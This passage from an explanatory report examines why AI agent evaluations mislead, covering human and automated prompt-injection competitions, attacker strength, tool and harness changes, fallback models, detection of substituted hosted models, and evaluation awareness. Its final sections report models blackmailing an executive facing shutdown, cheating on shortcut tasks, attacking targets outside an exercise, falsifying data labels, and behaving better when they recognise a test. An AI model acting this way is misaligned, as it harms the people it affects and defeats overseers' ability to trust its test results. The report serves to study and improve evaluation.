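Automated attackers also miss attacks that people find. The researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared results on the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker had tried. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A developer whose own automated attacker finds nothing therefore can't conclude that a group of motivated people would find nothing.

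The study left out defenses that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside content. Their design would have blocked the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios, because planted text can't change which tools such an agent calls. Nasr and colleagues say that these defenses suit a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. The shop's assistant could work this way when it looks up a parcel, but not when a customer's email determines what it has to do next.

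The models in the study are now old, but Anthropic's September 2026 coding test showed a similar pattern when a stronger attacker replaced the previous one. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also notes that many defenses looked effective at first but later proved much less robust.

### 464 people against 13 models

Gray Swan held a public competition, of the kind its IPI benchmark draws on, in which participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, but the published success rates exclude four that came from a trial round. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer hid this from the user.

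Participants succeeded against every model. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. It was 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

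Several companies whose models were attacked also sponsored the competition and employed some of the paper's co-authors. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which limits the scope for favoritism. Differences in attackers' skill and effort are harder to rule out. In the smaller competition by Nasr and colleagues, 23.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard filter on, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so it is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that people tried harder at one of them.

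After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5.

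A tester who built a fixed set from the Qwen attacks would therefore have measured an attack success rate of zero for Opus 4.5, even though people had breached it in a third of the scenarios. This is a particular risk for developers of the most resistant models, because most known attacks come from weaker models.

Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, more than 60,000 of them successful. The competition produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic has since stopped using because it considered the benchmark saturated. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the later competition, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests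 have to keep changing because attackers adapt.

### More attacks, weaker defense

Developers can respond by collecting more attacks and training their models to resist them. OpenAI says it built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, partly because human testers can't produce attacks in the volume and diversity that training needs. But an automated attacker doesn't necessarily provide both. In the *PIPETTE* experiment mentioned earlier (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tool that found 7,132 attacks led to a weaker defense than the one that found 4,282.

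The tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer in 33%. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the attacks each tool found, then tested each copy with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. They also added their own tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for attacks that use a new technique. The table shows in how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked.

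| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning from examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, learning from examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models but led to the weaker defense in three of the four rows. This is thin evidence that its attacks made worse training material. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and the third, 19 versus 11, has a *p*-value of about 0.1 if the results are treated as independent samples. The 40 tasks were also known weak spots, since simple attacks had already worked on all of them when Qwen3-4B had no protection, according to Help Net Security. The results do show that a much larger collection of attacks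 does not always bring a visible benefit.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it led to the strongest defense in every comparison, so size alone isn't harmful. He et al. argue that the other tools' repetitive attacks left the model open to other techniques. They measured variety with an AI grader that they haven't checked against human judgment, and they don't claim that variety explains the whole difference. They were also testing their own tool against its competitors.

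A smaller study, *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), supports the same conclusion. One automated tester found five attacks, all of the same type, while a group of testers found two attacks of different types. The random starting point of a search also affected the results more than its settings did, so a developer's good result from a single run of an automated attacker may be due to luck.

A buyer who looked only at fixed attacks could miss the difference between two defenses that He and colleagues tested on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.52% of the time on average against SecOPD, an earlier defense, and 0.48% of the time against a model trained with PIPETTE. But an adaptive attacker with up to 248 attempts per task breached SecOPD in 12 of 40 tasks and PIPETTE in 2.

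### Can a test attacker be too strong?

An attacker that optimizes against the test itself may be far stronger than anyone who emails the shop. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. When they tested filters, their automated attacker also had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could read the agent's conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, both of which a real attacker would usually have to guess.

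A high success rate is also compatible with a low everyday risk, since most emails are harmless:

risk per email = share of emails that contain an attack × success rate of those attacks.

If one email in 10,000 contained an attack and 20% of attacks worked, the shop would have one successful attack per 50,000 emails. These figures are made up, and the real share of emails that contain attacks is hard to measure. Google looked for planted instructions on the public web, where they are easier to observe. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers saw no particularly sophisticated attacks, although malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

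An informal challenge also suggests that attackers do worse in more ordinary conditions. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. At the 0.5% rate that Opus 4.5 had in Gray Swan's competition, about 30 attempts would have worked. The newer model, the single target and the assistant's explicit rules against obeying emails may each account for some of the difference. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

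Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert working alone could well exceed the average, and a criminal may stand to gain much more than a share of $40,000.

Real attackers can also buy a widely sold assistant and practice on it in private, so the shop might see only the one email that works. They don't all need to be skilled. One participant in the competition contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If someone published an attack like that, beginners could use it too, and both factors in the formula would rise.

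### Describing the attacker

Much of this disagreement goes away when a developer states what the attacker knew, what resources it had and how many attempts it made. Calling the attacker "adaptive" isn't enough. He and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows the defense, while security researchers use it for one who keeps refining an attack by interacting with the target. A test can include either without the other. Against MELON, information about the defense raised the automated attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%.

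The attacker's resources can matter even more. Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96% against MetaSecAlign, but He and colleagues, using a search method from the same study, measured only 12.5%. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario, while He and colleagues used a much smaller model and allowed up to 248. The defended model also differed, with 70 billion parameters in the first test and 8 billion in the second. Even without any defense, the smaller model was hijacked in only 17.5% of tasks. A developer who published the 12.5% without these details would make MetaSecAlign look far safer than the other result suggests.

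The number of attempts a test needs depends on the model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, the automated attacker needed a median of 13 attempts in the scenarios where it succeeded. Against GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58. A test that stopped at 15 attempts would have missed at least half of the scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeded against GPT-5 Mini.

Results also depend on whether the attacker can hold a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in alarming results, tested 15 models without added safeguards. SC Media reports that attackers' success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for longer conversations against GPT-5.4, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% against Amazon's Nova Micro. More exchanges therefore don't always make a test harder, and a ranking based on single messages may not hold for conversations.

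For the shop, different attackers call for different tests:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Attempts on the shop's setup or a copy | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends a published attack to thousands of companies | Nothing about the shop | One or two | A fixed set of recent attacks |
| A dishonest customer | The assistant's replies | Dozens | People or a program that see only the replies |
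| A criminal who buys the same assistant | The product and its safeguards | Hundreds or more, in private | An adaptive attacker with the same knowledge |

A low rate in the first row can be useful evidence, because bulk attacks take little effort to send. It is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence about the third row.

A commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode found no successful attacks, but an independent researcher later found some. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the attacks in the commissioned test had been optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the models in the results or to auto mode. They succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar safeguard, but in only 0.09% against the Claude models with no safeguard. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to block, so the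 absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that it stops them. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the later result rests on three or four successes in each set of five runs. That is enough to show that successful attacks exist, but too few runs to estimate how often they work.

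## Does a result still hold when the tools, the harness or the model served changes?

A product can become less reliable after a test even if nobody attacks it and the developer doesn't change the model. The company that makes a mail connector may rewrite it, or the shop may move its assistant to different software. Some requests may also go to a different model from the one the shop chose.

### When the tools change

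For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced 515 servers through their published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%.

To find out how such changes affect agents, the researchers wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Many old versions of the servers no longer run, so the researchers had a language model edit the servers' code instead. It made 11 kinds of change, based on changes real developers had made. Four kinds add, replace, remove or combine whole tools, four alter a tool's inputs, and three only rewrite descriptions. The edits had to preserve what the servers could already do. An AI judge scored from 1 to 10 how well agents fulfilled each task.

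| Model | Original servers | After three rounds of edits | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models scored almost the same on the original servers, so those scores gave a buyer no reason to prefer one. After five rounds of changes, Opus led by half a point. Newer models may cope better with such changes, but a test on unchanged servers wouldn't show whether they do.

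The agents' errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, but they did not choose unsuitable tools or write invalid calls much more often than before. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city and got every train. That search still worked after the edit, but the edited description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

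Adding a tool and clarifying a tool's description were among the most harmful changes for agents, even though programmers usually consider both safe because old calls keep working. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points and rewriting a description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. These figures are rough because the researchers divided the effect equally when several changes affected the same server.

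Part of the overall decline may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that had passed trial runs on the original servers, which gives those servers an advantage. They also tried 50 real older versions, and agents scored 4% to 12% lower on those than on the current ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues see this as confirmation, but since the lower scores came from the older software, the result supports the view that a score applies to the version the tasks were written for, and is weaker evidence on whether updates do harm. The benchmark also leaves out servers that need an access key. Companies tend to maintain those servers and update them more often, and they probably include most of the connectors a shop would use.

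### Which tool the agent picks

If the shop has connected two tools that can send email, a small edit to one can change which the assistant uses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models pairs of email tools that differed in one detail. When one tool's recipient field was called "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was called "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. The drop for "recipient_id" disappeared when both tools' recipient fields had the same written explanation, so the models may have taken the name to mean an account number.

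A tool's position in the list matters too. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models chose whichever came first in at least 92% of trials. A harness update that sorts tools differently could therefore send the shop's orders through software that nobody tested. But when a request asked for an email to be copied to a second person and only one email tool allowed this, every model chose that tool. Li and colleagues recorded only the models' choices and didn't run the tools, so they didn't measure how many tasks would have failed.

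*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that editing a tool's description, without changing what the tool does, can greatly increase how often models use it. Assertive wording was especially effective. A company that wants its tool used more therefore has a reason to keep rewriting the description.

Connecting more tools usually makes agents less accurate, as DynamicMCPBench showed, but the size of the effect varies. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models, now old, found the right tool about 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with 10. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the number of cloud-management tools grew. GatewayBench found a much smaller effect when agents could search for tools, so part of the problem is how the harness presents tools.

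### When the harness or the budget changes

A better harness can recover some of the performance a model loses when its tools change. When Liu, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory of earlier work, its score on the most heavily edited servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71, making up almost half of what it had lost. They report no run with the memory on the original servers, so it may raise scores there too.

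The harness also determines what happens after a tool fails. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, inserted faults between agents and their tools, in proportions based on problem reports from 1,774 MCP projects. Some agents handled the faults better than others, and the researchers suggest that error handling in the surrounding software matters more than the size of the model. A shop that switches to a larger model but builds a harness with worse error handling could end up with a less reliable assistant.

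In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, performance improved by up to 59% with ten times as many tokens and was still rising at 100 million, the highest budget tested. OpenAI concludes that a score on such a test describes a model under one harness and token budget, not the upper limit of its abilities. A finding that an agent failed to do something dangerous with 10 million tokens therefore gives little assurance about what the same agent could do with 100 million.

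OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the important information remained available to the model. Switching the harness to Claude Code changed both the score and the cost on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, though OpenAI doesn't give the figures. METR handled such a change well when it moved its tests to new software and added tasks, because it reported this and evaluated the models again.

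### From the product to the programming interface

A company can use a model through the developer's finished product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's own software send requests to the model. With an API, the company supplies most of the harness itself and may not get the product's safeguards.

In a browser test that VentureBeat cites from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% rate applies to two products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. According to VentureBeat, the API comes without those safeguards, so a business that reads the 0.5% figure and then builds its own browsing agent on the API would start from the 31.5% rate.

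The business can't correct for this by multiplying every product figure by 63, because in the coding test safeguards reduced the same model's rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, a factor of only 3.4. The business's own agent might also ask for approval before every purchase, or have access to far more data than Anthropic's test agent. Neither published figure would then be a good estimate.

Some safeguards do apply through the API but with different consequences. If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model normally answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, they get a notice that the model has stopped. The same email could therefore get a reply from an older model in the app and no reply from the shop's own assistant.

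### When an older model answers

Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, also passes some requests to other models. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did.

A customer of the shop could trigger the switch without knowing it. Anthropic says that the classifiers for Fable 5 and 5.1 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connectors. The apps notify the user of the switch, and the older model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. After one forwarded virus warning, the older model might therefore answer several unrelated questions.

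If the older model answers a share *s* of requests, the failure rate is

overall rate = *s* × older model's rate + (1 − *s*) × newer model's rate.

In Anthropic's September coding test of Fable 5.1, *s* was 95% and the overall attack success rate was 9.26%. All the successful attacks were against the older model, so its own rate was about 9.7%. At the same rates, a customer with an *s* of 5% would have an overall rate of 0.5%. That figure could be as high as 1.3%, because Fable answered only 369 requests itself, and the absence of successful attacks among them can't rule out a rate of up to 0.8% for Fable, even if the results are independent. The calculation also assumes that the requests that trigger a switch are no easier to attack than the others.

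If a developer publishes only the overall rate, customers can't adjust it to their own share. Anyone who uses the API can measure *s* fairly easily. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that the response names the model that answered, and the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, records this for every output. The issue extends beyond Fable, since Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists permitted replacements for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

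### The same open model on different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Hosts choose their own serving software and settings, and some compress the model to save money. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that hosts of the same model differ in speed and in how much text the model can process at once.

Hosts can also differ in how well the same model performs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents exaggerate how thoroughly they have searched a set of files. The same DeepSeek model missed 61% of the planted items when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. With only about 50 runs on each host, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. Willison (2025) describes similar differences for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Some of its scores changed within weeks because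 the hosts corrected their mistakes.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI built a set of tests for this problem after users reported strange results with its Kimi models. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the reports to wrong settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight graphics processors each. It includes long mathematics problems, which reveal damage from compressing the model that short tests miss.

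The part that deals with tools replays a fixed list of requests on the host. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version with 2,000 requests, compares the results with the answers that Moonshot's own service gave. For each request, the software notes whether the host's copy called a tool and whether Moonshot's did. Precision is the share of the host's calls for which Moonshot's service also made a call, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched. The two combine into a single score:

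F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of about 0.73 is the rough pass mark. The software also checks whether the inputs in each call have the required format.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong with an unaltered model. vLLM is free software for running models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2 on 4,000 requests and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main cause was a missing marker that tells the model to begin its reply. vLLM also garbled some empty messages and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form.

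After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Precision was 82% and recall 85%, for an F1 score of 0.84, well above the pass mark. A buyer who looked only at that score would have missed that 24% of the calls were still invalid. Moonshot's service had produced no invalid calls. In some cases the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that limits the model to the tools in the current request, and vLLM had no equivalent.

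The software compares the decision to call a tool and the format of the call, but not the content, so a copy could get a perfect result even if it sent every email to the wrong customer.

### Detecting a substituted model

Because Moonshot's requests are public, a dishonest host could recognize them and send only those to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses this tactic and another, in which the host answers some requests with the advertised model and others with a cheaper one. If the cheaper model answers 10% of requests at random, it handles at least one step in 65% of agent tasks that take ten requests.

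Testers can use statistical tests to check for a substituted model from its answers to ordinary questions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the tester uses a genuine copy of the model to generate many answers to each question, then ranks the host's answer among them. If the host runs the same model in the same way, its answers are equally likely to land at any rank.

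The difficulty is that honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way. One may use a higher temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, and another may discourage repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, observed that such settings shift all the answers together, while a part-time substitute produces a few answers that stand out. Their test runs the genuine model over each answer and measures how surprising the text is to it:

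*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

*s* is how unlikely the model considered each token, *H* is the average it would expect, and *σ*² is the variance. The test first finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran genuine copies of the model with 16 to 19 combinations of legitimate settings. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm once eight of 200 answers score above 3.

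The table shows how often the test detected a host that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

| Advertised model | Actual substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

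An older release of the same model is the hardest to detect. Doubling the number of answers raised two detection rates, from 33% to 62% and from 69% to 93%, but a third stayed at 0%. Under the same rules for setting the threshold, the ranking test never detected a 10% substitution by the main substitutes in the short-answer tests. Mei and colleagues adapted that test, so its inventors might get better results with it.

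False alarms were rare, at no more than 6.9% for any of the 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. They based that classification on the hosts' documentation and a short check of the settings, so they can't be certain that all 26 were honest. An alarm doesn't prove fraud, since one host that openly adds its own instructions to every request set it off in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. Heavily compressed copies of a model usually passed when the answers were short, although compression might matter to a buyer.

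An audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees and takes a few minutes of computing. However, the tester needs the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use this test to check which Claude or GPT model they are getting and depend on the name in the response.

### When to test again, and what to record

The evidence supports more retesting than most software updates would get. How much depends on the change:

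| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tool, new description, renamed field or different order | Tasks that use the tool or a similar one, plus attacks if the tool gives access to new data or actions |
| Removal of a tool that no task needs | A small sample of tasks |
| Different prompts, memory, retries or token budget | All ordinary tasks and attacks |
| Move from a product to the API, or a safeguard switched off | All attacks, plus tasks that call for the user's approval |
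| New model, new fallback model or looser blocking rules | Everything, with results separated by the model that answered |
| New host or serving software | A comparison of tool calls first, then ordinary tasks and attacks |

Someone has to notice the change first. The shop's software can save the tool list that each MCP server sends and compare it with the next list. This would catch the edited train description, but not a server that returns different data under the same description. Only repeating tasks can reveal that kind of change, which is one reason for a buyer to retest on a schedule as well as after a known change.

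"Assistant 4.1 with mail connector A" doesn't give enough information to check a claim a year later. OpenAI recommends recording the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the safeguards and the budget, including retries and time. Based on the findings on tools and hosts, the record should also include the complete tool list in its original order, each server's version, the host and its serving software, and the date. The log should identify the model that answered each request.

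For remote tools, the tester should also save the responses, because a version number is of little use if the server no longer runs. Nearly half of the servers that Liu, Hu and colleagues monitored were not working by the twelfth week.

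## Why can a developer's own tests miss failures that users meet?

A developer that retests after every change still can't test most of the setups its customers run. Suppose its platform offers 200 tools and a customer connects five of them. The number of possible sets is

200! / (5! × 195!) = 2,535,650,040,

or about 2.5 billion. At one test per second, trying each set once would take 80 years. If each tool can also be read-only, ask before making changes or make changes freely, every set has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible permission settings, and the total rises to about 616 billion. Customers' data adds further variety. The shop's database might contain two customers with the same name, for example, and the developer's test database might not.

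### What a sample of setups can cover

Thousands of tests, rather than billions, can be enough to find a failure that involves only two tools. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 tools, and each set of five tools contains ten pairs, so carefully chosen sets could cover every pair in little more than the theoretical minimum of 2,000 tests. Covering every group of three tools takes more than 131,000 tests. Groups of three matter because the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can come from three separate tools.

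Random sampling can estimate what share of all tool sets fail, yet miss a fault in a particular combination. If 3,000 randomly chosen sets produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all sets fail in that test. But any given pair of tools appears in only one of every 1,990 sets, or 0.05%, so a fault that occurs whenever a customer combines those two tools could still exist. The sample has a 22% chance of never including the pair, and a 98% chance of never including a given group of three.

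Thousands of shops might use the same popular mail connector with the same popular customer database. A developer can account for such common combinations by sampling setups in proportion to how many customers use them. The result then describes a typical customer's experience fairly well, but it is weak evidence about the experience of a customer with an unusual connector, and no evidence about a connector released after the test.

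### When the model recognizes a test

Even a test of the right setup can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways, comparing real ChatGPT conversations with several kinds of test. The tests included SWE-Bench, a public coding benchmark, and tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves.

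| Measure of awareness | Real conversations | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 61.87% | 29.06% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.80% | 0% |

Simple cues often gave the tests away, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Depending on the measure, GPT-5.2 recognized nearly all of the scheming tests or about a quarter of them. The top row shows that GPT-5.2 could identify a test when asked, but doesn't prove that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The bottom row leaves out any awareness that the model didn't write down.

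Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% to 100%. OpenAI reports that in 52% of the samples with this threat, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the counterfactual samples used for comparison.

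Anthropic used white-box testing, which examines a model's internal activity, to test Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript of an automated behavior audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more required evidence linking the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

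In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that the card barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behavior. This matters because awareness could affect whether the model refuses to do something harmful, or just whether it remarks that the scenario looks artificial. The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 52% because the two evaluators used different evidence, scenarios and thresholds.

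### Whether awareness changes behavior

To find out whether a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, researchers have to change only that awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 had never blackmailed the executive in this test, but its internal activity contained the concepts "fake" and "made up" before it answered. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report on the study, the model threatened the executive in some runs when the researchers suppressed these concepts. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the same pattern in Apollo's work, where covert harmful behavior increased when researchers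 removed awareness and decreased when they added it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the researcher added one line at the start telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls these results very tentative, and the experiment tested only one added line in an obviously artificial setting. If the results hold up, a developer whose test contained a similar hint would report about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 does on the same task without it.

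Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the test overstates the danger. The institute is cautious because models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before taking unauthorized actions.

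### How much a reassuring result loses

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 0.3%. In 52% of the trials, its reasoning shows that it recognized the test. A cautious tester could count only the other 480, which raises the limit only to 0.6%. But if the model had recognized 98% of the trials as tests, without always showing it in its reasoning, only 20 would be left, and the limit would be 14%.

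A model that behaves well everywhere would produce the same clean test record as one that behaves well only in tests. If a model can recognize tests, its clean record is therefore weaker evidence for the developer's claim, though this doesn't refute the claim. How much weaker depends on how much awareness the tester failed to detect. The trials discarded because the model showed awareness may also differ from the rest, since the most dangerous scenarios are often the least believable.

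In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Across its tests, Apollo also found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days.

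A model may recognize a test without saying so. The news site Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that a lower rate of stated awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model is less aware or that its awareness is less visible. Reading more of the reasoning doesn't always settle this. While training one experimental model, OpenAI saw reasoning about tests and graders so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

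Capability scores can also overstate how well a model will work for users. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the answers. A customer has no answer file for the model to decrypt, so these successes don't carry over to ordinary searches.

### Who chooses the tests

A developer decides which tests to run, which version of the model to use and which results to publish, and it makes more money if the results look good. This can distort the evidence without anyone reporting a false number. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer compares them on ten independent tests. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The developer could then publish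 only that result and advertise an improvement that doesn't exist. Even honest teams can bias their results if they look for bugs in a test after a bad result but not after a good one.

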